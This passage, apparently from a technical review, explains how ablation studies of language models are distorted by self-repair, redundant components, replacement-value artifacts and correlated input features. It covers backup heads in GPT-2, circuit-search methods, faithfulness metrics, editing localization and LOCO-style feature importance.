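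Rushing and Nanda also question whether backup name-movers are a separate kind of component. On other text, these heads sometimes move names while the model is intact. They also do so on the "Mary and John" sentences if they receive the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. One explanation is that each layer refines a running guess at the next token. An early head that moves the name also changes the stream in a way that stops later heads from moving it again, so if the early head is missing, a later one moves the name instead. On this view, robustness to ablation is a by-product of how the model normally works. Rushing and Nanda offer this explanation as speculation and note evidence against it, including that induction heads, which help the model continue repeated sequences, don't seem to be repaired.

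### Finding the backups

If a component matters only once another is gone, an investigator can look for it by removing the other one first. Gong and colleagues turned this idea into a method called conditional co-ablation. The investigator chooses a primary set, here the three name-movers, and then scores each of the other 141 heads as follows:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and measure how much the logits change.
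2. Ablate the primary set in a fresh run and record the logits.
3. Ablate the head as well, and measure how much the logits change from their values in step 2.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

A high score means that ablating the head had a larger effect once the primary set was removed. A head whose ablation has the same effect with or without the primary set scores zero, however large that effect is. Gong and colleagues measure the size of a change in output as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. This measure ignores any shift that raises all logits equally, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

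ROC-AUC measures how well the scores pick out the eight documented backups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen head that isn't one, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, and ordinary single ablation 0.603. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name-movers, without subtracting its effect before the removal, gave 0.758. Conditional co-ablation's average precision was lower, at 0.557, because some other heads ranked above the backups.

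Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups appeared simply because the model was damaged. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt task performance and changed the outputs. When they used these as the primary set, the score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The method therefore detects a relationship between particular heads.

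The high score is less impressive because Wang and colleagues originally picked the eight backups by ablating the name-movers and looking for heads that then wrote the right name, which favours any method that also measures heads after that ablation. Ranking heads by how much their direct contribution to the right name grows is closer to the original procedure and scores even higher, at 0.971. Conditional co-ablation has the advantage of not requiring the right answer.

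A freezing test gives more independent evidence. After removing the name-movers, Gong and colleagues froze eight heads at their outputs from the intact model so that they could not respond to the removal. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the right name's lead by a further 0.57 logits, and freezing the eight highest-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. The changes in the high-scoring heads account for much of the repair, and the documented list probably leaves out some heads that take part.

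The results are weaker outside this circuit. The scores correlated positively with repair, as measured by freezing, in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of primary head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. Gong and colleagues also used the method to add missing heads to induction circuits in eight other models. The heads selected this way did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. Someone who already knows what a circuit does may find its backups almost as well by looking for other heads that do the same thing.

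### Does anything switch on?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components already oppose a signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal releases that opposition. They call these components counterweights. Unlike a "backup" that sits idle until another part fails, a counterweight is already active before the removal.

An ordinary ablation measures the response to a single change, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on below some threshold from one that responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the size of the change. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for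 slightly over half of the total effect on the verdict.

Let a be a core neuron's activity on a statement and a′ its activity on the paired statement. They set the neuron to

m − λΔ/2, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a.

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits halfway between the two values and no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it takes the value for the opposite verdict. (So a lower dose means a larger disturbance.) At each dose they measured how much a later component contributes to the right verdict's lead, by swapping in that component's value from the paired statement and recording how far the lead falls. They propose that this contribution, E, follows a straight line:

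E = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ is the component's sensitivity to the core. A component is a counterweight if its γ is negative and a relay, which passes on the core's signal, if its γ is positive.

For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16. In the intact model, E is −2.95, so the neuron lowers the right verdict's lead by almost 3 logits. An investigator who moved the core to λ = 0 would see E rise by 1.16 to −1.79 and might call the neuron a backup, even though it still lowers the right verdict's lead.

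Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later "directions", mostly single neurons, and found a slope reliably different from zero in 68 of them. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at ½ and −½, where the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper where a component's input weights lined up with the core's output weights. Since ablation doesn't change these weights, this supports the claim that the connection exists beforehand.

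These results show that the responses are smooth, but they are weaker evidence that the responses follow a straight line. The new doses lie between the fitted ones, and a curve through the original three points predicted the responses at those doses better than the line did, although the curvature was small. Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off and the line usually fails. The experiments covered only one task and one answer position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere.

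They then tried the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, with two of the three name-movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that the core can influence followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppressing negative name-mover had the steepest slope, −0.89, which was seven times as steep as the next. Of the other six, five were heads that researchers had labelled backups, and one was the third name-mover.

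### Backups and counterweights compared

A small example shows which experiments can tell the two accounts apart. A primary component adds 1 to the right answer's lead. A second component is either a backup that adds 0.7 only when the primary is missing or a counterweight that subtracts 0.7 only when the primary is present.

| Right answer's lead | With a backup | With a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
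| Intact model | 1 | 0.3 |
| Primary removed | 0.7 | 0 |
| Second component removed | 1 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |
| Primary removed, second component frozen at its intact output | 0 | −0.7 |

Removing the primary lowers the lead by 0.3 in both columns, although its direct effect is 1. Freezing the second component then lowers the lead by a further 0.7 in both, so the freezing test can detect that a component's response matters but can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight. Removing only the second component distinguishes them, because the lead rises if it is a counterweight and stays the same if it is a backup. Conditional co-ablation also distinguishes them, because once the primary is gone, a backup's ablation effect grows from 0 to 0.7, while a counterweight's shrinks from 0.7 to 0.

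By these tests, GPT-2 small has both counterweights and backups. The negative name-movers behave like counterweights, since ablating either of them in the intact model increases the correct name's lead. The documented backups behave more like backups, since ablating them has a larger effect after the name-movers are ablated. Their combined direct contribution is already positive in the intact model, and it triples after that ablation.

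Ahmad and colleagues count most of these backups as counterweights because their slopes are negative. But a negative slope only means that a component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and backups do that too. The third name-mover also has a negative slope, yet it helps the intact model find the right name. Ahmad and colleagues make a good case that components respond gradually instead of switching on at a threshold. Gong and colleagues also saw the backups' contribution grow as they removed more name-movers. But this evidence does not establish the claim that all self-repair is released opposition.

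Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each kind of response contributes in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. When they removed the ten strongest heads that carry the right name to the output, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and changes in all the other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. Besides backups, the 0.51 would include any counterweights outside the known copy-suppression heads, such as opposing neurons in the MLPs.

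The share of the loss that a model restores also changes with its size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, more than it had lost, while the largest, with 12 billion, restored about 0.12. This is partly because the smallest model's copy-suppression heads normally subtract 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so they can restore much more by suppressing less.

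The 12-billion-parameter model still has backups. In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that had contributed 0.85 logits to its lead, and the lead fell by 0.58. When they also froze the heads that respond most, it fell by 0.88. Yet the attention heads' responses added up to only 0.07, possibly because many heads respond and some of their changes cancel out, though nobody has tested this. If the trend holds for other tasks, ablation will understate a component's direct effect less in larger models. So far the evidence comes from one family of artificial sentences.

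The studies also seem to disagree about normalization, but they changed the model in different ways. Rushing and Nanda found that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, whereas Ahmad and colleagues found that it explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Deleting a component usually shrinks the residual stream, but replacing a neuron's value with the one for the opposite verdict doesn't necessarily shrink it. Ahmad and colleagues say their check doesn't carry over to deletions.

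The effect of normalization also depends on what is measured. Normalization multiplies whatever is left, so a 2% increase adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only 0.06 when one answer leads another by 3. Rushing and Nanda measured single logits, while Ahmad and colleagues measured leads. Normalization doesn't explain the backups in GPT-2 small, though. When Gong and colleagues held the divisor at its value in the intact model, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and were easier to distinguish from other heads, with ROC-AUC rising from 0.941 to 0.983.

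### How to read an ablation

If a backup has taken over, a small total effect understates what the removed component was doing, and the investigator needs to remove both components to see it. If a counterweight has weakened instead, the total effect correctly measures the component's net contribution. The direct effect overstates that contribution because the counterweight was cancelling part of it before the removal.

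Ablating a counterweight can also make it look harmful when it isn't, because the right answer's lead grows without it. In the four smaller Pythia models, this lead rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls back. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression corrects this overshoot, although they have only shown that suppression and overshoot tend to develop together during training.

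The replacement value also matters because it sets the dose. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to zero pushes it past its normal value for "false". The same "removal" is then a dose of −4 on a true statement, far beyond a full reversal, and a dose of +4 on a false statement, which strengthens the correct signal. Replacing the activity with its average is safer, but the dose still varies. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced one name-mover's output with its average, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of the sentence pairs.

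Rushing and Nanda recommend not using zeros as replacement values, or holding normalization fixed during the ablation. They are fairly optimistic about circuit searches, which only need to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified, and complete repair can hide even an important component.

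Comparing direct and total effects can help find components whose removal the model fully repairs. A leave-one-out scan misses a component with a perfect backup, but the component can still have a large direct effect. Wang and colleagues found the name-movers by looking for large direct effects. This works only for components that write directly to the output. The heads that detect the repeated "John" act almost entirely through later heads, so neither measure would reveal one that had a perfect backup.

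## Which parts do circuit-finding methods miss?

A circuit search is a series of leave-one-out tests, so it can miss redundant components just as a single test can. ACDC, the automated search by Conmy and colleagues, cuts one connection at a time and keeps each cut that barely changes the output. Later tests therefore run on a model that earlier cuts have changed.

Researchers judge the remaining circuit by whether it is faithful and complete. A circuit is faithful if the model behaves much as before on the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It is complete if it includes everything that matters.

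Wang and colleagues tested completeness in GPT-2 small by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model, then checking whether the two still behaved alike. Suppose a circuit contains the three name-mover heads but none of their backups. Without the name-movers, the circuit has almost no way to output "Mary", while the full model loses only 5% of its logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, even though it may be faithful. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a simpler test in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They remove the whole circuit from the model. If the model still does the task, something outside the circuit must be able to do the same job.

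### Why a search keeps only one input to an OR gate

Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer to show how ACDC produces an incomplete circuit. Two attention heads each output 1, and an MLP layer combines their outputs x and y as

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The result is 1 if either head is on and 0 if both are off.

ACDC cuts the first head's connection and, because the output is still 1, makes the cut permanent. Cutting the second connection then drops the output to 0, so ACDC keeps that one. The finished circuit is perfectly faithful but contains only one of the two inputs, and the order of the search determines which.

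Conmy and colleagues also tried HISP, which estimates every component's effect from the slope of the output in the intact model. This takes much less computation than testing each component, but here it found neither head. With both heads on, the ReLU receives −1, and its output stays at zero if either head changes slightly, so both slopes are zero.

A third method trains a mask that switches off as much of the model as possible while preserving its output. It kept one of the two heads, along with several parts the circuit didn't need. Keeping both heads would have made the circuit larger but no more faithful.

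These searches can also miss components that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues ran them on the "Mary and John" task using logit difference, the searches didn't find the negative name-mover heads, because removing those heads improves the score. Measuring the change in all the output probabilities helped only when the threshold was very small.

### Noising and denoising

ACDC normally works by noising, which puts corrupted values into a run on a clean prompt. Denoising instead puts clean values into a run on a corrupted prompt. Chen and colleagues worked out what each procedure detects in an AND gate, an OR gate and an "ADDER" gate, their name for a sum. The table shows how each gate's output changes when a researcher alters one of its two inputs.

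| Gate | Noising: corrupt one input | Denoising: restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising detects both inputs to an AND gate, denoising detects both inputs to an OR gate, and either method detects the inputs to an ADDER. In a greedy search the changes accumulate, so denoising still finds one input to an AND gate. Restoring the first input has no effect, but the search leaves it restored, so restoring the second recovers the gate's output.

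The smallest faithful circuit therefore includes every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. Breaking every gate with as few cuts as possible requires cutting every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. So a search that rewards small, faithful circuits will drop redundant connections even if it works perfectly.

Chen and colleagues propose running both the noising and denoising tests on every connection. Their version of ACDC removes a connection only if the two effects together fall below the threshold. For gradient methods, they add the estimates from the clean and corrupted runs. For learned masks, they train one mask for each procedure and average the two, because training a single mask on both goals can make them interfere.

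They also run the two searches separately to label the gates. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of how circuits change during further training, adopts the combined method.

### Gate types in GPT-2 small

To check the labels on the "Mary and John" task, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two changed the output much more than removing one.

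The OR result is weak evidence, because a connection gets that label partly for having little effect when noised. The AND result is better evidence, because the labelling procedure never tests the effect of removing two connections together.

The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, it will include weak ADDER connections that the denoising search dropped, and these will be mislabelled as AND. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment. They fixed the noising circuit at 100 connections and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. AND labels were least reliable when the denoising circuit was much smaller, and OR labels when it was much larger, so Chen and colleagues chose circuits of about equal size.

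That choice makes it hard to measure how common each gate is. If two circuits have exactly the same size, the number of connections found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising, in any model. The measured shares also differ between search methods. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, a gradient method found far fewer OR connections, and a learned mask found mostly ADDER connections. Chen and colleagues explain that the gradient and mask methods favour connections with large individual effects, while an AND or OR gate's effect is shared among its inputs. So nobody can yet say what fraction of GPT-2 small's connections are redundant. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output under every method, which fits the largely additive effects that Yavuz found among neurons.

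Comparing the gates with the jobs that Wang and colleagues assigned to the heads by hand gives better evidence that the gate types are real. AND gates usually combine input from heads that do different jobs. For example, induction heads need input both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that look at the previous token. OR gates almost always receive input from several heads that do the same job, as when several induction heads feed one of the heads that steer the model away from "John".

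The combined method also finds more complete circuits. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on three tasks. Removing a circuit found by the combined method damaged the model's performance more than removing one found by noising. The gap was largest for the gradient method, which misses OR gates entirely.

Combined circuits also varied less between runs. With 1,000 connections on the "Mary and John" task, two noising circuits from the learned-mask method differed on about 90 more connections than two combined circuits did. The gap was 22 connections for ACDC and 5 for the gradient method. The toy example predicts this pattern, since learned masks and ACDC keep an arbitrary OR input and the gradient method keeps none. Some of the improvement for learned masks may come from averaging two masks.

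For ACDC and learned masks, combined circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits, so faithfulness alone would give a researcher no reason to prefer the more complete circuit. For the gradient method, combined circuits were clearly more faithful, because a noising search that misses both inputs to an OR gate loses the whole gate. Chen and colleagues nonetheless describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

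### Can another circuit do the same job?

If a search keeps one of several interchangeable parts, a different search can return a different circuit that works just as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits in small networks that each reproduced the network's behaviour with no error.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, language models contain faithful circuits with little overlap. A large model has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones must produce almost the same output. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, the small difference doesn't change the prediction. The proof doesn't show that a search will find these circuits or that the intact model relies on each of them.

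*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested how many connections in a circuit matter individually. On the "Mary and John" task, the median share that did was 0% in ordinary models and 15% after extra training designed to concentrate the behaviour in fewer connections. Cutting all the connections in a condensed circuit lowered accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 when the same number of random connections were cut, so the connections mattered as a group. Yet in five of the seven cases small enough for every subset to be checked, a smaller subset was also faithful.

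Two papers also provide evidence against large backup circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the connections that models use to distinguish living from non-living things, removed the resulting circuit, and searched again. In all four models, the second search recovered almost none of the behaviour. The paper notes that a backup might still exist if it were spread over many connections or if finding it required a different dataset. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to 0.44% in the other six.

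These results are compatible with redundancy among individual connections. If several interchangeable routes all pass through one shared component, removing the whole circuit removes that component and breaks every route, even though other routes can compensate for the loss of most single connections.

Some differences between circuits don't come from redundancy. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits could not replace one another.

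A model may also use different mechanisms on different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard searches average each connection's score over all prompts and return a single circuit. A connection that is essential on a tenth of the prompts could then score below one that helps slightly on all of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead extracts a circuit for each prompt and builds the task's circuit from the components that appear in enough of those circuits.

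### Effects that come from the replacement value

Circuit searches can also wrongly keep a component because the value that an ablation puts in place of its output can itself do damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this damage "spoofing", as distinct from "deletion", the loss of the component's information. The new value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the model's activity in a way that never happened during training.

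One solution, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones on average. To find that constant, the method starts from the component's mean output and adjusts it step by step. It uses the same constant for every prompt, so the constant carries no information about any particular prompt.

No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. The average damage from a random replacement is the average of the damage done by each constant it might take, and the best constant does no more damage than that. So if another replacement chosen without regard to the prompt has a larger effect, the excess must come from spoofing.

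Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP layers, using the "Mary and John" task. "Counterfactual" ablation replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information while keeping the rest of the prompt similar.

| Replacement | Effect of optimal ablation as a share of this method's effect (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
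|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample (value from a random prompt) | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost 90% of the effect of zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. The choice of value also changes which components look important, since zero ablation ranks them quite differently from counterfactual ablation.

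Yavuz's experiments show both problems. The 12 neurons from the capital-city experiment looked important only when Yavuz set them to zero. Their activity was typically about 2.5 and varied by only 0.12 between questions, so replacing it with its mean hardly changed it.

In the Lion King experiment and others like it, activity from an unrelated riddle also cut the right answer's lead, typically by 85% to 92% depending on the model. Much of the shift from "Scar" to "Simba" could therefore be disruption that had nothing to do with Simba.

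Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a constant fitted to the task, so it preserves anything the component does identically on every prompt. This helps researchers find which components distinguish Mary from John. But it may miss components that lead the model to output a name at all, because the constant can preserve their contribution.

A better replacement value doesn't solve redundancy either, because removing one input to an OR gate still has no effect. Gong and colleagues tried four replacement values when searching for the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The ROC-AUC of single ablation ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means. Conditional co-ablation, which tests each head again after removing the name-movers, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four values.

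### How a circuit's score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested the "Mary and John" circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had ablated each head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its mean output, separately at each position in the sentence, and reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference.

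Ablating individual connections instead raised the score, with a median well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Using values from other prompts or ignoring token positions lowered the score, and some combinations scored below zero, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name. Even calculating the percentage for each prompt before averaging, rather than after, raised the score substantially. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

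The test can even determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the value from another input therefore changes nothing, while setting the value to zero breaks the program.

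Conmy and colleagues counted this connection as part of the true circuit but searched for it by substituting values from other inputs, so their methods appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, and they adapted two of the three methods to work on connections. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. Researchers have to decide whether tracking position is part of the task before they call a connection missing.

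The choice of ablation method also affects how good manually found circuits appear. Under older ablation methods, Li and Janson found smaller "Mary and John" circuits with 84% to 85% less error than the manual one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. They argue that spoofing had made the manual circuit look worse than it was. However, optimal ablation makes circuits in general look better, because the constants that replace the missing components are tuned to reduce the error.

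Later work confirms that the choice of replacement values can matter a great deal, but not in every case. *Circuit Condensation* used values from corrupted prompts to find circuits for a Python documentation task. When it used mean values instead, the circuits scored 0.00 in two models, but one in a third model still scored 0.92.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible reduced its accuracy on this task to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zero, a mean or a value chosen for each prompt. This is unusually strong evidence because the ablation produced a different, coherent behaviour instead of just breaking the model. But the circuit was only partly complete by the paper's own test.

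### Ablating sparse features

Researchers can also ablate sparse features instead of heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a component's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a feature, which researchers ablate by subtracting it from the sum. Miller and colleagues list sparse features as one of several levels of detail for a circuit. Researchers who use them still have to make the other choices about how to ablate.

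Setting a sparse feature's activation to zero is more natural than setting a head's output to zero, because most features are inactive on most inputs. But zero can still be an unusual value for a feature that is active on every prompt in a task.

Redundant features can hide one another's effects when one is ablated, just as redundant heads do. The autoencoder also reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, and researchers often add back the part it misses so that the model runs normally. That part can carry the same information as the ablated feature, so the ablation may have little effect.

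Mueller re-examined the numbered-list circuit in Pythia 70M. It consisted of sparse features but had missed everything leading into one of them, which shows that using finer units doesn't guarantee completeness. Chen and colleagues studied gates between heads and MLP layers, so their results don't show how often sparse features back one another up.

### Is the most important site the best place to edit?

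In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a component's effect is a good guide to where to change a model. They used causal tracing, a form of denoising. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the clean output of a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the probability returned.

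"Does Localization Inform Editing?" compares causal tracing results for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with the success of ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by editing one layer. ROME's developers had chosen layer 6 partly because of average tracing results. But for individual facts, edits at layer 6 were slightly less successful when the tracing effect there was larger (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

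One weakness of this comparison is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, but tracing still explained at most 3.2% more of the variation. The link was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which closely imitates causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. The findings were similar when they located facts by zeroing activity, which is a leave-one-out test.

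Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. They conclude that causal tracing shows where a model carries a fact, and that where to intervene to change the fact is a separate question. On this reading, their results don't show that causal tracing is wrong.

A successful edit to part of a model also does not reliably show that the edited behaviour is located there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had picked such heads because their activity distinguished true answers from false ones. With a standard edit, these heads worked much better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just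 as well, and both sets came close to the result of training all the heads. They then tested 24 random heads individually and found five that worked equally well.

Localization may still help if it uses more than the size of a component's effect on the output. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) chose individual neurons to edit and changed facts more successfully than earlier methods based on causal tracing, which often disturbed similar but unrelated facts. However, the resulting text was somewhat less fluent.

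Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues that choosing components by their effect on the output often works no better than editing the whole model. They instead searched for the MLP layers that look up a fact, such as an athlete's sport, before later components turn it into an answer. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits to these layers held up better when they asked the model multiple-choice questions or retrained it on half of the edited facts.

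Their explanation is that output-based methods tend to select the components that extract a fact, leaving the fact itself in the model for other components to use. Editing the lookup layers also worked better than editing randomly chosen MLP layers or all MLP layers together, so the advantage didn't come simply from editing MLPs.

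## What goes wrong when input features carry the same information?

Input features often carry the same information. For example, a financial report may give the same figure in a chart and in the text, or a reviewer may call a film both "superb" and "excellent". To test how much a trained model uses one of these features, an investigator can mask it, for instance by replacing it with its average value. To test how much a model trained on the same data needs the feature, the investigator can refit the model without it. Statisticians call the refitting test LOCO, for "leave one covariate (input feature) out".

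### Masking and refitting give different answers

Suppose the quantity to predict is x₁ + x₂ plus some noise. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. A linear model that learns the correct coefficients, 1 and 1, makes no errors except those due to the noise.

If we refit the model without x₂, it can still use x₁ to predict part of x₂. The best guess at x₂ from x₁ is rx₁, so the new model predicts (1 + r)x₁. It misses x₂ − rx₁, which has variance 1 − r², so its mean squared error rises by that amount. Without either feature, the model can only predict 0, and the mean squared error rises by the variance of x₁ + x₂, which is 2 + 2r.

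| Rise in mean squared error | r = 0 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Refit without one feature | 1 | 0.0975 |
| Refit without both | 2 | 3.9 |
| Mask one feature with its mean | 1 | 1 |
| Mask both | 2 | 3.9 |

When two features are correlated at r = 0.95, each looks almost worthless when we refit the model without it. The two individual effects add up to 0.195, which is only 5% of the effect of removing both features together.

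Masking gives each feature an effect of 1 regardless of the correlation, because the other feature's coefficient stays at 1 and so can't compensate. The two effects add up to 2 rather than 3.9, because the errors from losing x₁ and x₂ usually have the same sign and reinforce each other when both features are masked.

A masking result describes one model, though, and another model could fit the data almost as well. At r = 0.95, a model that predicts 2x₁ and ignores x₂ has a squared error only 0.1 higher than the correct model's. Masking x₁ in that model raises the error by 3.8, and masking x₂ leaves it unchanged. So an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes should mask them. A hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a blood test should refit the model without it.

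### Inputs the model never saw

Masking can create inputs unlike any in the training data. At r = 0.95, the difference between x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If both features equal 2, masking x₂ with its mean produces the pair (2, 0), a difference of more than six standard deviations.

The linear model still behaves sensibly there, but a more flexible model might not. For example, a model could predict x₁ + x₂ but add 10 whenever the features differ by more than 1.5. If the features are normally distributed, about two cases in a million trigger the extra term, so training would hardly ever correct it. This model predicts 4 for the original case and 12 for the masked one. The leave-one-out effect of x₂ is therefore −8, which suggests that x₂ strongly lowered the prediction, when it actually contributed 2. Li and Janson's "spoofing" is the same problem for internal components.

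We could instead replace x₂ with a value that is plausible given x₁, here 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The input stays realistic, but x₁ again substitutes for x₂. The linear model then predicts (1 + r)x₁, exactly as the refitted model does, and the effect shrinks back to 0.0975. An investigator who masks one of two overlapping features must therefore choose between an unrealistic input and one that still contains much of the masked feature's information.

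### Removing pairs of features

One way to find overlapping features is to remove them in pairs. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, define a score for features j and k as

iLOCO = Δⱼ + Δₖ − Δⱼₖ,

where each Δ is the rise in prediction error after refitting without the features named. This is the pairwise interaction with its sign reversed. A positive score suggests that the features work together, as in an AND system, and a strongly negative one suggests that they are important but redundant. The linear example scores 0.195 − 3.9 = −3.705.

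Little and colleagues compute a confidence interval by training four models on half of the data: one with every feature, one without j, one without k and one without either. They combine the four errors into a score for each case in the other half. The 90% interval is the average score plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. They prove that in large samples it contains the true score about 90% of the time, if the cases are independent and extreme scores are rare enough. The interval applies to the models trained on that half, so a different learning algorithm could have a different true score.

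Refitting for every pair is slow, so they also offer a shortcut. They train thousands of small models, each on a random selection of cases and features. To predict without j and k, they average the models trained without either. For a dataset with 10,000 cases and 500 features, this took 194 seconds, compared with 5,481 seconds for the version that splits the data.

In simulations where two features had a correlation of 0.3 or 0.9, iLOCO reliably gave that pair the most negative score once the pair's effect on the target was strong enough. LOCO often failed to rank the two features as the most important, and the gap between the methods was wider at the higher correlation. In large samples, iLOCO's 90% intervals covered the true score of a non-interacting pair about 90% of the time or more. Each figure comes from 50 repetitions, so it could easily be off by several percentage points.

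A score near zero is harder to interpret, because synergy and redundancy can cancel. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, and the target is x₁ + x₂ + 1.03x₁x₂. With the best possible refitted models, the score is almost exactly zero, although the features overlap and interact. Positive scores can mislead too. In a dataset of car ratings, one of the highest-scoring pairs was "4 doors" and "5+ doors". Both columns describe the same variable, the number of doors, and no car can have both properties, so the score doesn't mean that they work together in any car.

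### Repeated facts in a prompt

Many language-model systems look up documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) measures each document's contribution using v(S), the log-probability that the model gives its original answer when it sees only the documents in S.

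A transformer can make up for a missing copy of a fact without being refit, because it computes new attention weights for every prompt and can attend to another copy. In the masked linear model, by contrast, each copy keeps its full effect. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.98 with two copies of a fact in the prompt, 0.97 with either one alone, and 0.05 with neither. Each copy then has a leave-one-out effect of 0.01 on the log-probability, while removing both has an effect of 2.98.

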